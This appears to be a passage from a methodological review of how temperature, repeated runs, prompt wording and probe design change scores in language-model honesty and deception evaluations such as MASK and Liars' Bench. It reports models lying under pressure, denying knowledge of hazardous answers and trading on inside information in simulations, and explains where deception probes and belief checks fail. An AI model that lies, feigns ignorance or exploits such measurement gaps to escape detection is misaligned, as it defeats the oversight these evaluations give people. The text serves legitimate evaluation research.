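Scores that compare a statement with an elicited belief have a second weakness. MASK elicits the belief three times and, if the answers disagree, treats the model as having no stable belief, which counts in the model's favour. In the example above, the share of questions on which three neutral answers agree drops from 95% to 41% as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2. The honesty score could then rise only because the model's stated beliefs were less consistent. Small models would probably gain most, since Ren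 and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often.

### One run or ten

A lying rate also depends on how many times the evaluators run each question. Suppose one model always lies on 10% of the questions and never on the others, while a second model lies 10% of the time on every question. Both score 10% on a single run. If the evaluators instead run each question ten times and count it as a lie if any answer is a lie, the first model still scores 10%. The second scores 65%, because the probability that all ten answers to a question are honest is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

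Ren and colleagues report two lying rates for 29 models on MASK. The single-run rate estimates how often a user would get a lie. The any-of-ten rate estimates the share of questions that can produce at least one lie in ten attempts. If none of the ten answers is a lie, a majority vote decides whether the example counts as honest or evasive. The two rates can behave quite differently, as six of the models show.

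| Model | Lies in one run | Lies in any of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% |

Measuring over ten runs instead of one raises the lying rate of all 29 models, by 8 to 31 points, and changes how some of them rank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 1.5B are practically tied on one run but almost 16 points apart on ten. Llama 3.1 8B lies less often than Claude on one run but more often on ten, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also change places.

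These increases are large, but much smaller than they would be if the lies were independent. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 26.6% chance of lying on every question, the any-of-ten rate would be 95%. The actual rate is 42.1%, so most of its lies come from the same questions each time, which gives the stable-trait view some support.

But part of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If a judge misclassifies 2% of honest answers as lies, and its errors are independent, a model that is always honest would score 2% on one run and 18% on ten.

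The negative correlation between computing power and honesty, one of the main findings on MASK, is weaker when honesty is measured over ten runs instead of one. When Ren and colleagues also left out examples on which the model had no stable belief, the correlation remained negative on one run but disappeared on ten. They conclude that larger models, when they are honest, are honest more consistently.

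Temperature and the number of runs cannot be considered separately. If decoding at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, all ten answers would be identical and the two rates would be equal. At higher temperatures the rates diverge, as the last column of the first table shows.

### Evidence that scores are stable

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested temperature most directly, in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They looked for deception in response to ordinary questions with no pressure to lie, using puzzles about who can contact whom. For each puzzle, they gave 16 models a list of facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" in random order, along with the rule that contacts can be chained. The models had to say whether the first person in the chain could reach the last. The answer is yes for a complete chain and no for a broken chain, which is missing one link.

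The deceptive intention score compares a model's accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle:

ρ = ½ log [ (C₁/B₁) × (C₂/B₂) ].

C₁ and B₁ are the shares of correct answers on complete and broken chains. C₂ and B₂ are the same shares when the question is reversed ("cannot contact"). Using both wordings cancels out a general preference for "yes" or "no". A model that gets 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken chains right under both wordings has a score of log 1.5 = 0.41. A positive score means the model tends to invent connections, and a negative score means it tends to deny them.

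The deceptive behaviour score, δ, measures how often a model contradicts itself. After the model answers a question about a broken chain, a follow-up in the same conversation asks about a shorter stretch that contains the same missing link. The researchers treat the answer to this easier question as the model's belief. They calculate the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, do the same for the reversed wording, and take the geometric mean of the two rates (the square root of their product). On puzzles with ten names, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 44.9% of cases under the direct wording and 17.4% under the reversed one, so its score is √(0.449 × 0.174) = 0.28. If either rate is 0, the combined score is also 0. OpenAI's o3-mini therefore scored 0 overall, although it contradicted itself in 10.4% of cases under the reversed wording.

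Both scores use the correct answers, which the researchers know because they built the puzzles. The researchers have no labels for whether each answer was honest, so the scores measure truth directly but honesty only indirectly. Because the scores need the correct answers, they can't be used on questions that nobody can answer.

They also don't reliably separate deception from weak reasoning. Wu, Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone proves deception, and treat high values on both as strong evidence of it. But a model that assumes a connection whenever it can't follow a long chain would score high on both without intending to deceive.

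The temperature check covered settings from 0 to 1 on OpenAI models, using puzzles with ten names, and both scores stayed largely the same. The behaviour scores had room to change, since those of the four GPT models ranged from 0.27 to 0.62 at this size. But the result is narrow. OpenAI's o-series models accept only a temperature of 1, so the check can have covered at most four of the 16 models, all from one developer. The main experiments went up to 80 names, and stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves only at 20. The answers were also single words, which give temperature fewer chances to affect the output than a speech or a press release would.

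The formula suggests two ways such averages can stay constant. The logit gaps may be so large that temperatures up to 1 make little difference, or increases on some questions may cancel decreases on others. In the second case, individual answers would be unstable, so a flat average doesn't show that a single transcript is repeatable.

In the first of two further checks, the researchers changed the length of the follow-up question on puzzles with 40 names. An easier follow-up generally raised the behaviour score, but the order of the models stayed nearly the same. They chose a follow-up half as long as the original because many models scored similarly high on much easier ones, which made the models hard to tell apart. This looks more like a shift in level than an interaction, though it concerns the design of the task rather than the temperature.

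The second check measured how answers varied across reworded questions. Strong models gave nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers to a given type of question, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B were closer to an even split. The scores' confidence intervals account for this variation.

### Evidence that sampling matters

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models to choose between options that people had labelled honest or deceptive in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when the truth would cost a pay rise. For each dilemma, the researchers sampled five passages of reasoning at temperature 1 and counted how often the last four led to the opposite recommendation from the first. Recommendations to deceive flipped much more often than recommendations to be honest, across models, datasets and lengths of reasoning.

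They interpret this as a sign that deception is a less stable state of the model. But the base rate could produce much of this pattern. Without any reasoning, the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of choosing honesty on every attempt at every dilemma. A deceptive first answer would then flip 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, although no dilemma would be less stable than any other. The flip rates would show that deception is fragile only if they differed by more than the base rate predicts.

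Yuan and colleagues have other evidence that avoids part of this problem. They tracked which option the model preferred, sentence by sentence, through its reasoning, using equal numbers of passages that switched to honesty and to deception. Stretches in which the model favoured deception were shorter than those in which it favoured honesty, even when it finally chose to deceive. Under either explanation, an evaluator who measures a lying rate by running each dilemma once will mark many cases as deceptive that wouldn't repeat if run again. The experiment resampled at only one temperature, so it shows that sampling matters but not how much temperature does.

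*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a larger effect of temperature itself. In a simulation where AI agents can trade on inside information, changing only the temperature shifted the violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, committed no violations in 27,000 trials of reworded scenarios at temperature 0.7, so a lower temperature could not reduce their observed rate. If temperature affects one model much more than another, the gap between their violation rates depends on the temperature used.

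Libert and colleagues conclude that an evaluation describes a whole configuration, including the model, the surrounding software, the tools and the sampling settings. This is close to the joint view. However, they measured illegal trading, and a model's lying rate may not respond to changes in configuration in the same way.

An older result is about how well a score works rather than how high it is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and answers that do are grouped together. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy of the three wordings is 0.94, but the entropy of the two meanings is 0.33.

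Kuhn and colleagues used this number to predict which answers were wrong. On trivia questions, the AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples were too similar to reveal uncertainty, and at higher ones the answers became less accurate. They point out that earlier work had used temperature 1 for a competing entropy measure, which would have put that measure at a disadvantage. The best setting of 0.5 was found using OPT, a family of models from 2022, and labels of correctness. They also warn that their method does not protect against a deceptive model.

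### Scores that temperature cannot change

Temperature rescales the logits after the network has produced them, so a fixed text gives the same activations, and the same probe score, at every temperature. Temperature can change the probe's score only when the model writes the text itself. Whether the model writes its own text also affects comparisons between models.

Evaluators can also avoid sampling when answers are short. In part of their study, Yuan and colleagues presented the dilemma and read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" directly, which gives the expected rate of deceptive choices. This does not work for paragraph-length lies, because there are too many possible paragraphs.

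Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) report in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically compute the log-probabilities they return from the raw logits. The returned values therefore correspond to a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user has chosen for sampling.

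For the question with a logit gap of 2, an evaluator who samples at temperature 0.5 would see a reported probability of 0.88 while actually getting the preferred answer 98% of the time. With two options, the conversion is

p at temperature T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)],

where p is the reported probability. Squaring 0.88 and 0.12 and rescaling them so that they add up to 1 gives 0.98. With more options the calculation needs the probabilities of all of them, and OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 per token when Moslonka and colleagues wrote.

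They see the fixed scale as an advantage because an uncertainty score built on it does not depend directly on the user's settings. In longer answers, the score still depends on temperature indirectly, because temperature influences which words the model writes first, and those words change the probabilities of everything that follows. An evaluator can test an interface by requesting the first token's log-probabilities for one prompt at two temperatures. If the values match apart from tiny rounding differences, they come from the raw logits.

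### Why temperature 0 is not a neutral choice

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Many evaluators choose greedy decoding because it seems to remove randomness.

The same prompt can still give different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four digits of precision, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each step rounds back down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

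The order changes because servers process several users' requests in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, following work at Thinking Machines Lab, that the calculations can be repeatable for a given batch, but the result for one request may still depend on which other requests share the batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since it controls only the random draw.

Hardware and number formats also matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Going from two processors to four generally made the top token's probability vary more. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed most of the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two ways to make output exactly repeatable, both of which are somewhat slower. One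 makes the calculations independent of the batch, and the other checks the output afterwards and redoes the parts that differ. Few outside evaluators can ask a company to use either method.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding errors shift token probabilities, so they may affect results at higher temperatures as well as in greedy decoding. Sampling noise will usually hide the effect there.

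Temperature 0 would not be the best setting even if it gave the same answer every time. It shows only the model's most likely answer, so a model that lies 12% of the time on every question would appear completely honest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that it can also make an estimate less precise. Suppose the chance of an honest answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so that its variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, chances below one half become 0 and those above become 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average is about 2.9 points if evaluators average many samples per question at temperature 1, and 5 points at temperature 0, where more samples don't help.

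Changing the temperature can also shift the average score. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the mean score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. It recommends drawing more samples, or using token probabilities where the answer is short enough.

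### When a model does not expose the setting

Some companies don't let users set the temperature. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, therefore uses temperature 0 where the interface allows it and the provider's default elsewhere. As a result, the models it compares don't all use the same decoding settings.

A difference in sampling temperature matters more when the gap between two models' scores is small. On the benchmark's passive deception tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 44.17%, and a difference in temperature is unlikely to explain all of that gap. For active deception, the rates were 3.33% and 2.50%. This gap of less than one point is too small to rank the two models, given that their decoding may have differed.

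Wu, Du and colleagues did the opposite and ran every model at temperature 1, the only value that all of them accepted. This is the better default for comparing models, and extra samples can offset the added noise. The models still aren't equally random, because the same temperature has less effect on a model with large logit gaps. Using each provider's default temperature is also defensible if the aim is to describe what customers get, but the score then measures the product and not the model alone.

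If some of the models let evaluators set the temperature, evaluators can run those models at several temperatures and report how much the score changes. If it changes by 10 points, a 5-point lead over a model with a hidden temperature setting means little. Taking more samples at one temperature is no substitute, because it only makes the score at that temperature more precise.

### An experiment that would settle the question

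A crossed design could measure the interaction between model and temperature directly. For instance, it could run eight open-weight models from several developers on the same 1,000 pressure prompts at temperatures 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, repeating each prompt ten times at each temperature, for a total of 320,000 answers. Running the models on the evaluators' own machines, with calculations that do not depend on the batch, would keep rounding differences out of the results at temperature 0.

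An experiment should vary the temperature for the neutral questions separately from the temperature for the pressure prompts. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a higher honesty score came from fewer lies or from fewer stable beliefs. Researchers could calculate the single-run rate, the any-of-ten rate and the entropy from the same answers. They could also use a probe to score these answers and a fixed set of texts, whose scores should not change at all with temperature.

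Ten runs per prompt would be enough to detect fairly small interactions, meaning changes in the gap between two models' lying rates from one temperature to another. Measuring such a change takes four rates. If each is around 30% and comes from one run of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the change is up to about 2.9 points, so an interaction of 5 points could easily be chance. With ten runs, the standard error falls to at most about 0.9 points for that set of prompts. Evaluators could then rank models at any shared temperature if the gaps changed by only a point or two, but if the gaps changed by as much as the models differ, a ranking would hold only for the temperature at which it was measured.

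## How much does prompt wording change the score?

Unlike temperature, prompt wording can change a probe's score for a fixed text, because the network processes the prompt together with the text. An indirect honesty score can involve three prompts, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

- The template is the fixed text around each test question, such as "True or false? The answer is".
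- The belief prompt is the neutral question whose answer evaluators take as the model's belief.
- The framing prompt is the instruction that researchers vary to build contrast pairs, such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person".

A new template changes the text that evaluators score. A new belief prompt changes what they compare a statement with, and a new framing prompt changes the probe.

### Templates

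Burns and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies across prompt templates. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy over about nine templates, then averaged each model's standard deviations over the ten datasets. The table gives these averages for five models.

| Method | Standard deviation of accuracy across templates |
|---|---|
| Model's own (zero-shot) answers | 6.9 points |
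| The same, corrected for bias towards one option | 6.1 points |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained with labels | 2.4 points |

The standard deviation across templates is 6.9 points for the model's own answers, so scores from two randomly chosen templates typically differ by about 10 points (6.9 × √2). For CCS, the typical difference is 4.5 points. The standard deviation fell most on UnifiedQA, from 9.6 points for the model's own answers to 2.7 for CCS.

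How strongly this supports the stable-trait view depends on how the researchers fitted the probes. They normally fitted each CCS probe on all of a dataset's templates together, after centring the activations separately for each template. The 3.2 points therefore describe how one probe performs on templates it was trained on. Probes fitted on a single template each could differ much more, and an evaluator who has written only one template will have that kind of probe.

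Farquhar and colleagues fitted probes to one template at a time, using the Chinchilla model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A second template began by instructing a "Professor Smith" to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A third kept these instructions but left out the professor. The researchers copied the instructions from the original TruthfulQA paper so that nobody could suspect them of designing a prompt to produce the effect.

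Accuracy was lower with the default template than with the other two, especially for principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means. On two other models, the differences between templates were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should give the same result with or without an instruction to read questions literally.

Many TruthfulQA questions have both a popular answer and a literal one, so the instruction is arguably relevant. The evaluator still has to choose a template, and picking the one with the highest accuracy requires labels, which indirect scores are supposed to do without.

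### What cluster normalisation repairs

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to make unsupervised probes less sensitive to irrelevant features of the prompt by changing how they centred the activations before fitting a probe.

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Differences between the two texts, including which one is true, should cancel out, while anything they share, such as an added word, remains.
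2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from every "positive" text and the average "negative" activation from every "negative" text, and rescale the results.
4. Fit CCS or PCA as usual.

The Banana/Shed experiment shows why this can work. Suppose an unwanted direction has the value +1 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and −1 for the other two combinations. Across the whole dataset, the "positive" texts average 0 on this direction, so ordinary centring leaves it untouched. Within the "Shed" cluster, every "positive" text has the value +1, so subtracting their average sets them all to 0 and removes the unwanted direction.

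The truth direction survives if each cluster has as many favourable reviews as unfavourable ones, because the "positive" texts in a cluster are then true half the time and average 0 along that direction. It would disappear if the algorithm put all the favourable reviews in one cluster. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the averaged activations contain no information about truth.

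They repeated several of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B. The table shows accuracy with ordinary centring before the arrow and with cluster normalisation after it. The first two rows use film reviews, and the other three use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions.

| Prompt | CCS | PCA | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
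| Alice's opinion added | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |
| Default template | 66% → 65% | 66% → 66% | 81% |
| Literal template | 73% → 74% | 79% → 79% | 81% |
| Professor template | 76% → 76% | 79% → 79% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation reversed most of the drop in score caused by random words and, for CCS, by Alice's opinion. It did not reduce the differences between templates. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that the templates contain no distracting feature to remove, and that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge itself.

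Another possible explanation is that the template changed how easily a method without labels could find the useful information in the activations. In the last column, a probe trained with labels was 81% accurate under all three templates, so the activations seem to have contained equally useful information each time. This fits the prominence view, although equal accuracy does not prove that the labelled probes used the same direction.

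More drastic rewording can also damage the information that a labelled probe relies on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the statements themselves by adding typos, altering word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained their probes on the altered statements, so any loss of accuracy could not come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text.

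On simple statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before Haller and colleagues altered the text. The AUROC fell as the altered text became less probable to the model. Performance fell faster when they asked the model whether a statement was true than when they used either of the two kinds of probe. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that probes are less sensitive to wording than a model's answers. On exam questions, the decline remained when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly.

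### Belief prompts

A score that compares a model's statements with its beliefs depends on how well the prompt elicits those beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such beliefs are. They described patients to four models and asked for the probability of a condition, such as heart disease or diabetes. Each of the four medical tasks had 200 cases, and the models answered each case five times.

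They then asked again with a note saying that the squared error would determine the score. This note should make no difference to a model that reports its belief. If the model believes that the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. The best report is the belief itself.

| Model | Spread over repeats of one prompt | Difference expected from noise | Difference between the prompts |
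|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.218 |
| Mean | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.123 |

The spread is a standard deviation, and the difference in the last column is a root mean square. A difference between two noisy answers contains the noise of both, so the third column multiplies the spread by √2 to make the two comparable. Three of the models have differences below this adjusted spread, so it probably allows for more noise than there is, but Llama's difference is well above it.

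Llama's answers about diabetes varied by only 0.04 across repeats of the standard prompt, but the note changed them by 0.25. An evaluator who only repeated the question would have thought the belief was very stable.

Prompt wording matters most on questions where the model is unsure, because a shift in probability is more likely to reverse a yes-or-no belief there. A drop from 0.60 to 0.35 changes the answer from "yes" to "no", while the same drop from 0.95 to 0.70 leaves it at "yes".

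Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities included all the information they used to make decisions. In separate conversations, each model made a diagnosis or declined to. If the stated probability included everything, adding the decision to it would not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. But the decision contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding it reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 15% on average for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the other models, though for two of those the reduction could be zero. A stated probability can therefore leave out information that the model uses elsewhere.

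Some honesty scores also depend on whether the model has a belief at all. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. These include asking the model for its confidence, asking whether it needs more information, and adding "none of the above" to the options. The researchers then added spaces or typos, shuffled the options, or put a simple worked example before the question.

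Shuffling the options often changed which questions a method flagged as unknown. A method based on Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence made the same decision before and after shuffling on 74% of questions. But of the questions it flagged at least once, it flagged only 20% both times. In a test of 1,000 questions, that would be roughly 70 flagged both times and 260 flagged only once.

The average score can stay the same even when different questions are flagged. One method asks the model to reconsider whether its answer was right. On Mistral 7B, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unknown questions it finds, was 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts. But when the answer options were shuffled, only 46% of the questions flagged at least once were flagged both times.

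Different methods disagreed even more. On one dataset, some pairs of methods made the same decision about Mistral on only 7% of questions. Agreement this low means that one method classed nearly all questions as known and the other nearly all as unknown. Zhao and colleagues found that some automatically chosen thresholds were extreme enough to cause this, so wording is not the only source of disagreement.

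### What a wrong belief does to a count of lies

Suppose a model lies on a share λ of yes-or-no questions, and the belief prompt gives the wrong belief on a share ε, independently of whether the model lies. A wrong belief makes an honest statement look like a lie and a lie look honest. The measured lying rate is therefore

λ(1 − ε) + (1 − λ)ε.

If a model lies on 10% of questions and the belief prompt records the wrong belief on 2%, the measured lying rate is 11.6%. With a prompt that records the wrong belief on 12%, the measured rate rises to 19.6%, even though the model's answers under pressure are the same. For a model that lies on 90% of questions, the second prompt would lower the measured rate to 80.4%, because these errors pull rates towards 50%.

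Asking three times, as MASK does, protects against random errors. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time and all three are right 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases they disagree, so MASK records no stable belief. But if the wording causes the error, all three answers are wrong in the same way, and MASK records a false belief as stable. The indirect questions that MASK adds for yes-or-no facts offer some protection because they use different wording.

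Errors can also be related to the lies. If the belief prompt suggests the same false answer as the pressure prompt, the statement and the supposed belief agree, so the lie is not counted.

### Framing prompts

The largest measured effect of wording comes from the prompts researchers use to build probes. Natarajan and colleagues fitted their 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B and calculated each probe's AUROC on 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three datasets. They then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

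| Source of variation in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Framing prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else, including interactions | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares come from an analysis of variance. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each probe's AUROC and the overall average. To find the share due to the framing prompt, the analysis replaces each AUROC with the average for all probes that use the same prompt, recalculates this sum, and divides it by the total. It does the same for the layers and the other choices.

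Here is an invented example with two prompts and two layers.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Prompt B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Each prompt average is 0.10 from the overall average, which contributes 4 × 0.10² = 0.04 to the variation. Each layer average is 0.02 away, which contributes 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016. The total is 0.0416, so the prompt accounts for 96% of the variation and the layer for 4%.

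Now suppose the researchers also try an early layer where both probes are guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. The prompt's share drops to 25% and the layer's share rises to 62%, with the rest due to their interaction. The four original probes haven't changed, but the shares depend on which options the researchers try, and a different set of options can give very different shares.

Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, so their 2.7% does not show that layer choice matters little in general. The prompt's share would also depend on how different the framing prompts were. It would probably shrink if they were near-paraphrases and grow if they included prompts about something other than deception. The study's prompts include seven control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play, and there is no reason to expect a probe built from one of these to detect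 lies.

Prompt wording can account for a large share of the variation in scores even when the scores vary little, so the size of the differences also matters. In some cases, they were large. On MASK questions about well-known facts, a probe from the default framing prompt had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe from a prompt about giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697. On a dataset in which models try to convince a user of something, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.984, and the best alternative had 0.985.

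An instruction unrelated to deception can still change a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. The directions that separated true from false statements differed significantly between the two conditions. The instruction could also make a probe work better on other factual tasks.

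The effect on a score depends on the angle between the directions. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If true and false statements are one unit apart along the new direction, they are only 0.6 units apart along the old probe's direction, and a threshold chosen for the full gap may misclassify many statements. However, two different directions can both separate true from false statements well, so a low similarity alone does not show that one of the probes is wrong. Poulis and colleagues measured correctness, so their result applies to honesty only indirectly.

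### Different kinds of deception or measurement error

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception has many forms, so a probe for concealment and a probe for white lies should give different results. They therefore don't regard the sensitivity to framing prompts as a flaw. They wrote framing prompts for 16 kinds of deception. The deceptive prompt for a white lie asks for a pleasant falsehood that spares someone's feelings, and the one for concealment asks the model to hide how it knows something or to omit context.

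For each of ten datasets, at least one of these 16 probes beat the default. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the default prompt, 0.721 with the single prompt that did best on a separate sample, and 0.797 with the best of the 16 for each dataset. The last figure is probably higher than one could expect on new data, because the researchers chose the winners after seeing the labels. Picking the best of 16 would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance.

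Each dataset was split in half to check whether the best probe had come first by luck. The probe that scored highest on one half also scored highest on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. The differences between probes are therefore largely real. But they may not come from differences between kinds of deception, since a prompt that works well for some unrelated reason would also score highest on both halves.

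A better test used new examples of each kind of deception, so the researchers knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe beat the default probe for 12 of the 16 kinds and was among the top three for 8, whereas chance would give about 3. This supports the argument in part, but the matching probe missed the top three for half the kinds, and many other probes also did very well on some kinds, such as evasion and hoaxes.

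The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave closely related scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 prompts lead to a smaller number of underlying directions. This counts against the idea that each prompt measures its own kind of deception, but it also shows that prompts with quite different wording can produce similar scores.

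Some probes may not measure deception at all. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe for outright lies correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react to a breach of the role, and that the other probe may partly detect whether the statement is correct. A probe that detects correctness would do well on any test where every lie is a false statement, but would also flag a sincere mistake as a lie.

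The effect of wording is hard to isolate, mainly because each kind of deception had only one pair of prompts. A difference between the concealment probe and the white-lie probe could come from the kind of deception or from the specific words. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote 34 pairs that don't target any one kind, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies", or a version that repeats "Be honest" several times. Differences among the probes built from these pairs can't come from the kind of deception, but the published shares don't separate variation among these probes from variation between kinds of deception.

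In Noël's experiment on evaluation awareness, different ways of announcing a test produced very different probe directions, which suggests that wording alone can matter a great deal. A direct test for deception would use several differently worded pairs for each of the 16 kinds, for example five, and apply all 80 probes to the same answers. An analysis of variance could then split the prompt's share of the variance into differences between kinds and differences between wordings of the same kind.

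If the sensitivity is legitimate, the five concealment probes should give similar scores and detect concealment better than other kinds of deception. They should not flag sincere mistakes or honest answers that break a role. If the five probes flag 10%, 45%, 20%, 60% and 15% of the same answers, most of the variation is measurement error.

Evaluators can average scores over different wordings of the same kind of prompt, but concealment, white lies and forgery need separate scores, because a joint average would depend on how many prompts of each kind the evaluators wrote.

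## Do layer, token choice, probe type and threshold matter?

Once the framing prompts are settled, evaluators who use a probe still have to turn activations into a number. That takes five choices.

1. Choose the layer from which the probe reads activations.
2. Choose the tokens and pool them, which usually means averaging their values.
3. Fit a direction or a classifier to the training examples.
4. Decide which end of the direction means "deceptive".
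5. Set the threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive.

All of these except the threshold can change the AUROC.

### Layers

Layer choice explained only 2.7% to 5.8% of the variation in AUROC in the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues, but the three layers they tried on Gemma 2 9B (20, 25 and 31 of 42) cover only the stretch from about the middle of the network to three quarters of the way through. When they trained probes on labelled examples from the test datasets themselves, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations at layer 20 therefore contained nearly everything a probe would need, so probing a few layers later could improve the results only a little.

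Larger changes of layer can matter much more. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. The benchmark's makers had trained a probe on layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe on layer 40, the middle of the network. The table compares the AUROCs.

| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
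|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Lying about insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The probe ranked denials of knowledge almost perfectly backwards at layer 20 but ranked them well at layer 40. Its ranking of lies about insider trading got worse between the same two layers. These changes partly cancel, so mean AUROC rose by only 0.10, much less than the individual results changed.

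When Al Zami and colleagues ran the recipe themselves at both layers, the mean AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.778, but the share of lies flagged at the benchmark's threshold fell from 49% to 28%.

They also built a direction from role-play. They averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and subtracted the average for honest characters, such as a fact checker. The next table gives the direction's AUROC at four depths in each model, using one dataset to choose the sign and the others for testing.

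| Model and layers | Early layer | Just before the middle | Middle | Just after the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (20, 36, 40, 44 of 80) | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (20, 36, 40, 44 of 80) | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.478 |
| Mistral Small 24B (9, 18, 20, 22 of 40) | 0.565 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.646 |
| Gemma 3 27B (8, 28, 31, 34 of 62) | 0.515 | 0.425 | 0.921 | 0.832 |

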